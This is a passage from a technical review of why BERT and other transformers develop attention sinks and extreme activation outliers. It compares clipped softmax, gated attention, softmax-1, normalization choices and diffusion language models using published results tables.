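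Bondarenko and colleagues also looked at attention maps from the retrained models and still found no-op patterns in several heads. In the clipped model, high weights were closer to 1 and low ones were more evenly spread. In the gated model, the maps looked quite different because the gates produced part of the no-op. These examples come from a few texts and don't measure the total attention [SEP] receives. They show that heads can perform no-ops without strong outliers, but not whether BERT's preference for [SEP] became weaker.

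### Clipped BERT does worse after fine-tuning

When Liao and Monz repeated the clipping experiment, they reproduced its effect on outliers, which shrank in three sizes of BERT. In BERT-base, the largest activation fell from 3,857 to 79 and the W8A8 perplexity from over 4,600 to 4.93. In BERT-large, which started with much weaker outliers, the largest activation fell from 151 to 41.

They then fine-tuned BERT-base on GLUE at 16-bit precision, which Bondarenko and colleagues had not done. The average score was 81.7 with ordinary softmax and about 68 with clipping, and the clipped model did worse on every task.

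Liao and Monz blame the length of the input. They derive this by assuming that clipping cuts off no weights, in which case the weights for a 128-token input would add up to −2.175. That is impossible, since clipped weights can't be negative. But their conclusion still makes sense, because the cut-off stays at 0.0244 while an even share grows as the input gets shorter. Below 41 tokens, an even share is larger than the cut-off. In a 20-token input, a head that spreads its attention evenly would keep a total weight of

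$$20 \times \left(\frac{1.025}{20} - 0.025\right) = 0.525$$

A head that learned during pre-training to do nothing in this way would now add about half of an average over all the tokens.

Their remedy, normalized clipped softmax, adjusts the lower stretch to the length of the input, which keeps the cut-off at about three times an even share of attention. It raised the GLUE average to 73.8, so input length explains some of the loss, but less than half. Another possible cause is that clipped weights pass no gradient, which would make it hard for fine-tuning to reopen connections that pre-training has closed. Whatever its cause, the loss is a stronger argument against using clipped softmax in BERT than against the link between no-ops and outliers.

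### The failure on OPT

OPT-125m is a decoder, a model that predicts the next token from the tokens before it, and it applies LayerNorm before each block. Gating worked on this model, but clipping failed. Compared with ordinary softmax, clipping lowered the largest activation from 340 to 63.2 but raised kurtosis from 1,778 to 19,728 and W8A8 perplexity from 21.18 to 37.20.

This comparison is partly unfair to clipping because the clipped and gated models in the main results also had weight decay on their LayerNorm scales, but the ordinary model did not. *Quantizable Transformers* includes an ordinary model with the same weight decay in its appendix.

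| Attention in OPT-125m | Decay on LayerNorm scales | Largest activation | Kurtosis | Perplexity, full precision | Perplexity, W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 340 | 1,778 | 15.84 | 21.18 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 87.7 | 2,080 | 15.96 | 39.46 |
| Clipped | Yes | 63.2 | 19,728 | 16.29 | 37.20 |
| Gated | Yes | 8.7 | 18.9 | 15.55 | 16.02 |

Clipping barely changed quantized perplexity relative to the matched model, so weight decay probably caused the apparent harm. Kurtosis, however, was higher with clipping in both comparisons. Kurtosis can rise while the largest value falls if fewer values are extreme or if the ordinary values shrink. If a fraction $f$ of the values were equally large and the rest negligible, kurtosis would be about $1/f$. By this rough calculation, a 512-token input would have about 190 extreme values in the matched ordinary model and 20 in the clipped one.

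Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for the failure. Liao and Monz suggest that it happens because each token in a decoder attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In a 512-token text, the last token can spread its attention over all 512 tokens, while the first can attend only to itself. With the lower stretch used for OPT, about −0.023, a head needs at least 44 tokens to bring its output to zero by spreading its attention evenly. At the first 43 positions it needs another way to do nothing, which would fit a model whose remaining outliers are few but extreme.

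To correct for this, they made the lower stretch depend on the token's position. The largest activation then fell only to 241, and the W8A8 perplexity to 18.33. This may be because their setting puts the cut-off at about a tenth of an even share. A head that spreads its attention evenly keeps 90% of its output, so this version is close to ordinary softmax. On the larger OPT-350m, their method did much worse after quantization than ordinary softmax.

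It seems more important that a head can easily make its output small at any token than that its attention weights can reach exactly zero. Bondarenko and colleagues argued that a no-op requires exact zeros and that trying to produce them makes outliers grow. But gating prevents large outliers where clipping fails, even though it provides no exact zeros and keeps the ordinary softmax, whose gradient never vanishes.

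Gating was less effective in a larger model. In OPT-1.3B it reduced the W8A8 perplexity from 990 to 29.95, still far above the 12.21 at full precision. A small change outside the softmax can also remove outliers. In the main results for a vision transformer, accuracy at W8A8 rose from 69.24% to 79.77% with clipping and 79.82% with gating, but those two models also had an extra LayerNorm near the input. Ordinary attention with that LayerNorm reached 79.62%. Without it, clipping still reached 78.71% and gating 79.16%, so either the LayerNorm or the change to attention was enough on its own.

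### Adding a vector or shrinking the output

Attention to a nearly empty token might be useful because it adds a small constant vector that the network needs, as a bias does, or because it reduces what the other tokens contribute. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) distinguished between these explanations by training versions of GPT-2 with different kinds of attention. They count an activation as an outlier if its magnitude is more than 1,000 times the average.

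| Attention in GPT-2 | Outliers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes |
| Ordinary, plus a fixed learned vector | Yes |
| Ordinary, plus a learned vector whose strength depends on the input | Yes |
| Extra learned key and value inside the softmax | No |
| Output multiplied by a learned factor that depends on the input | No |
| Sigmoid of each score instead of softmax | No |

The most informative comparison is between the third and fourth rows. Both models have an extra key $k'$ and value $v'$, and add $v'$ in proportion to how well the query matches $k'$. In the fourth row, attention to the extra key reduces attention to the real tokens, whereas in the third the real tokens keep their full weights. Outliers disappeared only in the fourth row's model, so their role seems to be to reduce what a head takes from other tokens rather than to add a vector.

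The extra key also shows that the difficulty in ordinary attention comes from having to compute the key of [SEP] from a hidden state that has passed through LayerNorm. With the extra key, softmax still has to concentrate on one key, and no weight is ever exactly zero, but $k'$ is a free parameter that training can make as large as necessary.

Multiplying the attention output by a learned factor added less than 0.1% to GPT-2's parameters and barely changed its perplexity, which was 26.95 with the factor and 27.24 without it. With 8-bit weights, the perplexities were 29.22 and 93.44. An and colleagues conclude that softmax is the root cause of outliers. However, they used the same training set-up for every version, so they could not have detected a contribution from the optimiser.

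### Softmax and the optimiser together

Kaul and colleagues varied both. They replaced softmax with a function they call softmax-1, which has an extra 1 in the denominator:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1 + \sum_l \exp(s_{il})}$$

Softmax-1 is equivalent to ordinary softmax with an added empty token whose score is always 0 and whose value vector is zero. If all 128 tokens in an input have a score of −10, ordinary softmax gives each of them 1/128 of the attention. Softmax-1 gives them less than 0.6% in total, so the head outputs almost nothing without needing any token to score far above the others.

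They also designed OrthoAdam, an optimiser that stops Adam from favouring individual coordinates. It rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rescaling, and rotates the step back. The table gives the results for a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. Its second column shows how often the first token received the most attention, across all heads and tokens.

| Change | First token attended most | Kurtosis at first token | Kurtosis at other tokens |
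|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 515 | 142 |
| Softmax-1 | 2.4% | 175 | 144 |
| OrthoAdam | 42.4% | 446 | 20 |
| Both | 1.9% | 10 | 7 |

Softmax-1 removed the attention sink and left the outliers at other tokens unchanged. OrthoAdam did roughly the opposite. Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention sinks and outliers are unrelated and need separate solutions.

The outliers at the sink depend heavily on softmax, so "unrelated" goes too far. Softmax-1 cut the largest activation at the first token from 7,018 to 1,134, but only from 1,015 to 968 at the other tokens. The clean division also does not hold in the paper's Llama2 model of the same size, where OrthoAdam alone changed almost nothing. Kurtosis at the other tokens was 170.0 before and 169.5 after, and fell to 6.9 only when the softmax was changed as well.

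The normalization also affects kurtosis. All these models normalize with a single scale shared by all coordinates. In shorter training runs that combined softmax-1 and OrthoAdam, kurtosis was 3.0 with a shared scale but 188 with ordinary LayerNorm, which BERT uses.

The GPT-2 results suggest that BERT's outliers may have two sources. Coordinates 308 and 381 are large at almost every token and even larger at [SEP]. The part shared by all tokens could come from the optimiser and the separate LayerNorm scales, and the excess at [SEP] could come from softmax. BERT trained with clipped softmax has a kurtosis of 80, far below standard BERT's 3,076 but well above the 3 of a normal distribution, which is compatible with this explanation. Nobody has published a count of the remaining outliers by token, which would show whether the ones at [SEP] disappeared.

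A decoder's first token is the only one that every other token can attend to. When Kaul and colleagues let the first ten tokens of a GPT-2 input attend to one another freely, the fifth token became the sink. So the need for a sink doesn't determine which token serves as one. In BERT, where all tokens can attend to one another, [SEP] is an obvious candidate because it is always present.

### Gates in large language models

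Gated attention has since moved from small experiments into large models. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared more than 30 variants, mainly in a model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token. Their best design, which gates each number in a head's output separately, lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Qwen3-Next, a production model announced in September 2025, uses this kind of gate.

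Several variants work as controls for the no-op hypothesis. The activation figures are the largest value in each layer's output, averaged over the layers.

| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| One per number in the head's output | 4.8% | 94 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 98 |
| One per number, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 |
| One per number, the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 |
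| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 |

The gate that can't go below 0.5 is the most useful control. It has the same inputs and nearly the same form as the best gate, but it can't turn a head off. With this gate, the sink and the large activations both remained, so adding a multiplication to the attention layer is not enough by itself to remove them. A gate that ignores the input also did poorly, as expected if heads need to be off at some tokens and on at others.

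The improvement in perplexity is weaker evidence that no-ops are a burden for ordinary heads, because Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the non-linear step that a gate adds between the value matrix and the output projection. Normalizing each head's output without a gate also lowered perplexity, to 5.847.

Gating the value vectors removes most of the large activations, but the first token still gets nearly 30% of the attention, which poses a problem for the hypothesis. Qiu and colleagues conclude that an attention sink doesn't require massive activations. They also write that this gating doesn't reduce attention to the first token, but their figures show a drop of more than a third.

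Large activations may serve mainly to keep the sink's value vector small, by making its hidden state nearly the same in every text. A gate on the values can shrink that vector directly, so a gated network could keep its sink without the large activation. If the activation's main purpose were instead to raise the sink's attention score, a network that still has a sink should still need it. Outliers would help attention heads perform no-ops under either explanation. Researchers could test the value-vector explanation in BERT by retraining with gates on the values and checking whether [SEP] keeps its attention after the outliers have gone.

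Gated attention doesn't remove every reason for outliers. Qiu and colleagues argue in their 2026 study of a 24-billion-parameter model that networks also use outliers to rescale vectors during normalization. Storing the model's numbers in 4 bits lowered its benchmark score by 1.50 points with gated attention and by 1.23 when the normalization layers had gates too. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) uses clipped softmax and gated attention as baselines on models such as LLaMA-3.2-1B, and reports smaller outliers from changing both the attention over tokens and the connections between layers.

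### Could the sink come first?

All these experiments change how a head can do nothing, and in each of them outliers shrink. Bondarenko and colleagues take this to mean that outliers are a means of creating sinks. But outliers would also shrink if sinks caused them, because a network without sinks would then lack that cause.

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, describe how the second route could work. During training, the gradient for a token's value vector is a sum over all the tokens that attend to it:

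$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i \alpha_{ij}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}$$

In a 128-token input, the attention weights a token receives add up to 1 on average. If every token gives [SEP] 0.9 of its attention, the weights [SEP] receives add up to about 115. Its value vector could therefore receive a far larger gradient than any other, if the contributions from different tokens don't cancel out. Clark and colleagues found small gradients at [SEP], which is consistent with this because they measured the effect of changing an attention weight, not a value vector.

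Kim and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that this concentrated gradient leads to massive activations. A gate would weaken the process by scaling down each term in the sum. Kim and colleagues trained a language model based on Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter decoder, with and without gates.

| Measurement | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | 8.4% | 1.3% |
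| Gradient at the first token's value vector, relative to the average of the others | 25.4 | 5.67 |
| Largest activation | 320 | 67.4 |

Another test used a separate gated model with about a billion parameters. It kept the attention weights and incoming gradients fixed and recalculated the first token's gradient as if the gates were fully open. The gradient became much larger in every layer, so the gates directly weaken the gradient that reaches the first token as well as reducing attention to it.

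Kim and colleagues show that gates reduce both the gradient and the activation outliers, but did not reduce the gradient alone to test whether it causes the outliers. Timing doesn't settle this either, because in their ungated model, the first token's share of attention and the gradient at its value vector grew during the same training run and in the same middle-to-late layers.

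## Other transformers: which findings carry over

Kim and colleagues did not test the effect of reducing only the gradient at an attention sink. Another group has since done so, but in decoder language models. Whether its result applies to BERT depends on what the two kinds of network have in common. BERT has a separator in every input, lets all tokens attend to one another, and applies LayerNorm after each residual addition. Other transformers lack at least one of these features, so comparing them with BERT helps show which features matter.

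### Vision transformers use background patches

Images have no separators, full stops or commas. In a small vision transformer with 22 million parameters, Bondarenko and colleagues found that most outliers in the output of layer 11 fell on uninformative patches, such as parts of the background. A head in the next layer gave most of its attention to the same patches. Their value vectors were shorter than those of other patches, though not as close to zero as in BERT. The researchers suggest that the model may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to shrink these vectors further.

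The pattern therefore doesn't require a separator, only tokens with little content. The evidence is weaker than for BERT, because it comes from example images, with no count comparable to the 97% of BERT's outliers that occur at delimiters. BERT can recognise [SEP] from its embedding, but the vision transformer must first identify which patches are uninformative, because the background is in a different place in every image.

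Darcet and colleagues gave vision transformers extra learned tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes registers as dedicated positions that absorb attention and can improve the network's representations, but adds that they can become sinks themselves. A register resembles [SEP], which is also always present and has almost no content. Adding such a token seems to move the sink without removing the need for one.

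Outlier tokens also cause much of the damage when vision encoders are quantized. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) compared using a single quantization range per tensor with quantizing the outlier tokens separately.

| Model | Full precision | Single range | Outlier tokens separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 68.32 | 34.01 | 55.83 |
| SigLIP-B/16 | 76.05 | 69.71 | 74.54 |
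| SigLIP2-B/16 | 78.47 | 26.04 | 74.54 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 83.26 | 19.20 | 76.58 |

Separating these tokens recovers about 90% of the loss in DINOv2 and 64% in CLIP. SigLIP loses 6 points with a single range, while its successor SigLIP2 loses 52, so similar networks can have very different outliers. The same was true of the BERT-base models that two groups trained on the same sources.

### Decoders use the first token

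In a decoder language model, the sink is usually the first token, whatever that token is. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) credits Xiao and colleagues with reporting this in 2023. In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues introduced the term "massive activations". In LLaMA2-7B, they found these activations in two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. Their values stayed largely the same from text to text.

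Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested how much the first token's identity matters by putting each of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 vocabulary entries first. Of these, 31,887 developed massive activations, but the same entries rarely did so in later positions. In BERT, position can't be the whole explanation, because the position of [SEP] depends on the length of the text.

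Unlike later tokens, the first token in a decoder can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text and mixes in no other token's content. Experiments in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi et al., 2026) suggest that this isolation contributes to both sinks and massive activations.

BERT's tokens can all attend to one another, so none is isolated the way a decoder's first token is. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that full stops and newlines in decoders also become isolated, when heads in the early layers make them attend mostly to themselves. Clark and colleagues found that BERT's separators behave similarly. A decoder's first token and BERT's [SEP] may therefore share isolation from the rest of the text. To show that this isolation causes BERT's outliers, researchers would have to find that separators become isolated before the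 layer where their outliers appear.

Gu and colleagues also changed which token became the sink. They trained decoders with about 60 million parameters, excluding word embeddings, and counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of its attention on average. By this measure, 18.18% of heads had one. When they put a fixed token second or third in every training sequence, the sink moved to that position. When they did not train the model to predict the first five tokens, the sink could fall on any of those five, not just the first. Both conditions apply to [SEP], which appears in every BERT input and which BERT never has to predict.

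The same study provides a strong test of the no-op. Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra learned key that belonged to no token and paired it with a value vector fixed before training. They varied the length of this vector across models.

| Length of the fixed value vector | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Heads with a sink on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.34% | 0.00% |
| 1 | 70.03% | 0.06% |
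| 5 | 44.43% | 3.71% |
| 20 | 1.51% | 25.88% |

Heads attended to the extra key when doing so added little to their output. As its value vector grew longer, they went back to attending to the first token, and massive activations returned. The loss on held-out text stayed between 3.71 and 3.72 throughout. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found only a correlation between heavy attention to [SEP] and short vectors. Here the researchers controlled the length, so the result shows that a long value vector makes a token a worse sink, at least in small decoders.

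### How a massive activation forms and lasts

In a pre-norm network, a huge value stays in the running sum until another block cancels it. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the massive activations to the FFN of layer 2. The FFN of layer 31, the second-to-last layer, cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. The blocks in between add hundreds or thousands of times less to those coordinates.

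They also worked out why several coordinates become extreme together. For a token with massive activations, the FFN's output at an affected coordinate $k$ is roughly

$$\text{FFN}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the token's normalized vector, $\lambda_k$ is a very large number, and $s$ is a direction that all the affected coordinates share. If $h$ lines up with $s$, all of them become large at once, in fixed proportions. Most tokens have almost no component along $s$, so the FFN leaves them at an ordinary size.

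*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also traces massive activations to one layer in each of several model families. In Qwen3-4B, this is layer 7. Before this layer, the first token's values are about as large as those of other tokens. The normalization before the layer's FFN enlarges the first token's vector because it is concentrated in coordinates with large learned scales. The FFN then enlarges it much further, and attention sinks appear in the next layer.

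Bondarenko and colleagues proposed the same order for BERT, from the FFN of one layer to the attention of the next. But the finding that outliers originate in a single layer can't carry over to BERT, because its LayerNorm rescales every sum. To have outliers in all twelve layers, BERT has to produce large raw values repeatedly.

### Does pre-norm make outliers and sinks coincide?

Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that massive activations and sinks have different functions. A massive activation makes a token's normalized vector almost the same in every text, so the network can use it like extra parameters. A sink works within a single head, reducing what that head takes from distant tokens. They conclude that the two coincide because modern language models are pre-norm.

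To test this, they trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and varied the normalization. The attention sink figures use Gu and colleagues' measure.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich (also normalizes each block's output) | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with input normalization only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
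| DynamicTanh (squashes each coordinate separately) | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Massive activations shrank by a factor of at least seven in all three alternatives, but sinks remained common and the models predicted text at least as well. Another experiment had the opposite effect. Computing the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 reduced the share of heads with a sink to 13.0% and raised the largest activation to 38,470, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. So widespread sinks and massive activations don't have to occur together in a decoder.

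The type of FFN made less difference. With GeLU, the activation function BERT uses, the largest activation was 3,369 and 69.3% of heads had a sink. BERT's older FFN design is therefore no reason to expect it to behave differently.

BERT seems to contradict the conclusion about pre-norm, because it is post-norm, yet its outliers occur mostly at the tokens that many heads attend to. "Massive activation" and "outlier" may refer to different things, BERT's training may produce the overlap in some other way, or the claim about pre-norm may be too broad.

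Part of the conflict comes from differing definitions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured the running sum between layers. The equivalent in BERT is the hidden state after LayerNorm, which bounds its values too tightly to allow massive activations. By their 2026 measure, BERT has sinks without massive activations, as they would predict for a network that isn't pre-norm.

Gu and colleagues found the same arrangement in a post-norm decoder that predicts the next token, so training doesn't seem to be the explanation. In that decoder, 13.54% of heads had a sink on the first token, compared with 18.18% in the pre-norm version. Massive activations were present before the LayerNorm and absent after it. The overlap therefore doesn't require a model to predict masked words or attend in both directions, as BERT does.

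That leaves the claim about pre-norm, which has to become narrower. None of the four designs in the table is post-norm. The closest is the sandwich, but it differs from BERT in a crucial way:

$$\text{Sandwich: } x + \text{Norm}(F(\text{Norm}(x))) \qquad\quad \text{BERT: } \text{LayerNorm}(x + F(x))$$

Sandwich normalization limits a block's output before adding it to the residual stream. With 4,096 coordinates, a block can add at most 64 times a learned scale to any one of them. BERT's FFN can output a value of any size, which LayerNorm then turns into a vector dominated by a few coordinates. Both BERT and a pre-norm decoder combine unlimited block outputs with a normalization that acts on the whole vector. This combination seems to let outliers and sinks occur together, and pre-norm determines how long the outliers last.

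The finding that sinks can form without large outliers may well apply to BERT, but it doesn't show that a trained BERT could work without its outliers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* traces sinks in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters to massive activations, and reports that targeted ablations support this. These results can both be true, because a trained network may depend on its outliers even though the same network, trained under other conditions, would have formed sinks another way. Ablation and retraining experiments on BERT differ in the same way.

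### Outliers as protection against large gradients

It is unclear why the raw values become so large, since after normalization a very large value and an enormous one have nearly the same effect on attention scores. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw a similar lack of connection between activation size and attention sinks when they trained without weight decay. The largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, while the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 33.8%.

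In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) look for the reason in the concentrated gradient that Kim and colleagues also described. The first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average of the next 31 tokens, both in four pre-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in models that Chen and colleagues trained themselves.

A large activation weakens this gradient before it reaches earlier layers. Let $x$ be the vector that enters RMSNorm, a form of LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the mean, and let $y$ be its output. Then

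$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} \right\rVert \;\le\; \frac{\max_j |\gamma_j|}{\text{rms}(x)} \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial y} \right\rVert$$

where $\text{rms}(x)$ is the typical size of the coordinates of $x$, and $\gamma_j$ are the learned scales. Making $x$ a hundred times larger lowers this limit a hundredfold. Unlike the effect on attention scores, this one doesn't level off.

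If massive activations exist to weaken the gradient, a network with another way to weaken it should have smaller ones. Chen and colleagues provided one by rescaling each value vector:

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2 + C}\; v$$

Here $C$ is a learned positive number. A vector whose squared length is nine times $C$ keeps 90% of its length, while one whose squared length is a ninth of $C$ keeps 10%. The gradient shrinks by the same factor in every direction except along $v$, where it shrinks less. The change mainly affects sinks, because their value vectors are short.

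In a model with 300 million parameters, rescaling reduced the first token's gradient from about 40 times the average for other early tokens to 5.6 times. The massive activations became much smaller, but the sinks remained and grew slightly stronger in several layers. Sinks and activations changed in the same way in a model with a billion parameters.

Rescaling also makes the sink's value vector even shorter, and that alone could have removed the need for outliers. Chen and colleagues therefore trained another version, changing only the gradients and leaving the value vectors as they were. Massive activations shrank by a similar amount, and substantial sinks remained. This is good evidence that the gradient at a sink helps cause massive activations in these decoders.

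Bondarenko and colleagues proposed that heads in BERT need outliers to concentrate attention on [SEP]. The gradient account reverses that order, with outliers arising in response to concentrated attention. Results from gated attention can't show which account is right, because gating changes both the attention sink and the gradient.

The same mechanism could operate in BERT. Its LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation of the sum $x + \text{FFN}(x)$, so a large raw value at [SEP] reduces the gradient that passes back through that sum. In a pre-norm network, part of the gradient bypasses the normalization through the residual path. But BERT's residual path also goes through LayerNorm, so an outlier at [SEP] would weaken the whole gradient there. This might matter little, because BERT makes no prediction at [SEP].

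Chen and colleagues tested only Llama-like decoders. Retraining BERT with their gradient-only change would directly test whether BERT needs large outliers to create its sinks. If the outliers at [SEP] shrank while heads continued to attend to that token, BERT would not need them.

### Outliers as a way to rescale other coordinates

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose that outliers rescale the other coordinates of a vector. Suppose 767 coordinates have magnitude 1 and the last has magnitude 100. RMSNorm divides the vector by about 3.7, so the 767 coordinates shrink to 0.27. A network can therefore scale all the other coordinates up or down by changing one large one.

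If that is the purpose of the outlier, its value after normalization is not needed. In one of their models, most of the learned scales in RMSNorm were close to 1, but the scale at the outlier coordinate fell as low as 0.004. The researchers compare this with a sink in softmax attention. A sink's high score reduces the weights of the other tokens, while its short value vector keeps it from contributing much to the output.

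BERT only partly fits this account. Coordinate 381 has small LayerNorm scales, as a rescaling coordinate should. But coordinate 308 has the largest scale in four layers, which suggests that later blocks use its value.

Qiu and colleagues distinguish massive activations, which occur at a few tokens, from coordinates that are large at nearly every token, which they call residual sinks. They write that BERT's outliers largely correspond to massive activations. This agrees with the counts from layers 10 and 11, where nearly all outliers occurred at delimiters, mostly in coordinates 180 and 720. Coordinates 308 and 381 are large at almost every token, so they look more like residual sinks.

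Massive activations and residual sinks respond differently to changes in attention. Replacing softmax with linear attention, which doesn't make the weights add up to 1, cut the largest activation from about 6,000 to 510. The massive activations disappeared, but the residual sinks remained. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which give heads a learned sink that isn't one of the input tokens, also have residual sinks but no massive activations.

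If coordinates 308 and 381 are residual sinks, removing them may have hurt BERT's accuracy mainly by changing the size of every token's other coordinates. In that case, we could learn little about [SEP] from the drop in accuracy.

The studies disagree about whether a network needs this kind of rescaling. DynamicTanh makes it impossible because it transforms each coordinate separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw no drop in quality with DynamicTanh, while Qiu and colleagues saw the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model rise from 1.964 to 2.216, equivalent to 29% higher perplexity.

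The learning rate may explain much of this. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model at a rate of 0.0043, but the DynamicTanh version was stable only at 0.0005. The standard rate in the other study was 0.0003. Rescaling may therefore matter mainly because it lets a network train stably at a high learning rate. The two studies also used different data and model sizes, so this is only a likely explanation.

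### Newer encoders

The most informative comparisons would be with encoders that resemble BERT but change one ingredient. *NeoBERT* (2025) lists the designs of several.

| Encoder | Normalization | Position information | FFN activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and RoBERTa | Post-norm | Learned position vectors | GeLU |
| NomicBERT | Post-norm | Rotary | SwiGLU |
| ModernBERT | Pre-norm | Rotary | GeGLU |
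| NeoBERT | Pre-norm (RMSNorm) | Rotary | SwiGLU |

Rotary encoding rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the network doesn't add position vectors to its input. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, 2024) describes ModernBERT, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens and accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens.

RoBERTa has attention sinks like BERT's. *Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning* (2024) reports that the three most-attended tokens in these encoders together receive about 60% of the attention, and that they include [SEP], full stops and tokens at the start of the text. No published measurements of outliers or sinks were found for ModernBERT, NeoBERT or the multilingual encoders EuroBERT and mmBERT.

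Results from decoders suggest that ModernBERT and NeoBERT should have massive activations that last through many layers, probably at their separators. In NomicBERT, the largest values should appear only before each LayerNorm, as in BERT. If ModernBERT's separators drew heavy attention without any large activations, that would be strong evidence against the argument that pre-norm mainly affects how long outliers last.

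Rotary encoding is unlikely to remove sinks. Gu and colleagues trained decoders with six ways of handling position, including no position encoding, and all of them developed sinks. Rotary encoding could change where sinks form, though. Ruscio and colleagues link the shift from the start token to the end token in BERT-like encoders to learned position vectors. If they are right, the shift should be weaker in NomicBERT, which uses rotary encoding instead.

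### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models are the large models most similar to BERT for which attention measurements have been published. They start with a row of mask tokens and replace them with words over many steps. At each step, every token can attend to every other, and the network predicts masked tokens much as BERT does. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found sinks in all of them.

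The best comparison is LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model trained from scratch. Of the sinks that Rulli and colleagues detected in it, 37% were whitespace tokens, 37% were mask symbols, and 5% were full stops. Like BERT's separators, these tokens carry little content. Many of the sinks moved as the model filled in the text, sometimes lasting only a single step. Dream-7B, which started from a decoder's weights, has sinks that depend more on position and usually move from right to left.

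No token can meet the detection rule as published. Rulli and colleagues define a token's score as the average attention it receives, which can't exceed 1, yet they require a sink to score at least 3 above the other tokens' average. They presumably used totals or some other scaling. Not knowing which makes their percentages hard to compare with other studies, but it doesn't affect the sinks that are plainly visible in their attention maps.

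They also blocked attention to the strongest sinks and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Sinks blocked | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B | MMaDA-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (decoder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

Blocking one sink ruins the decoder but barely affects the diffusion models. Rulli and colleagues suggest that attention in both directions lets heads route attention elsewhere, and that the models postpone words when their confidence in them drops. The no-op account similarly suggests that a head that loses one harmless token can use another, since a diffusion model's input contains many mask symbols and whitespace tokens. The test may also have missed some sinks, because the researchers used the previous step's attention maps to choose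 which tokens to block, and sinks can move between steps.

BERT's inputs usually contain a second [SEP], a [CLS] and some punctuation, which could substitute for a blocked [SEP]. This gives BERT more substitutes than a decoder but fewer than a diffusion model. If heads only need a harmless token to attend to, blocking one [SEP] should do little damage, but blocking it and all its substitutes should do a great deal.

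LLaDA shows that neither separators nor a fixed sink position is necessary for sinks in a network that predicts masked words. It doesn't show whether outliers are necessary, because Rulli and colleagues measured attention, not activations. Recording LLaDA's FFN outputs at successive steps would show whether large values appear at a token when it becomes a sink and disappear when the sink moves.
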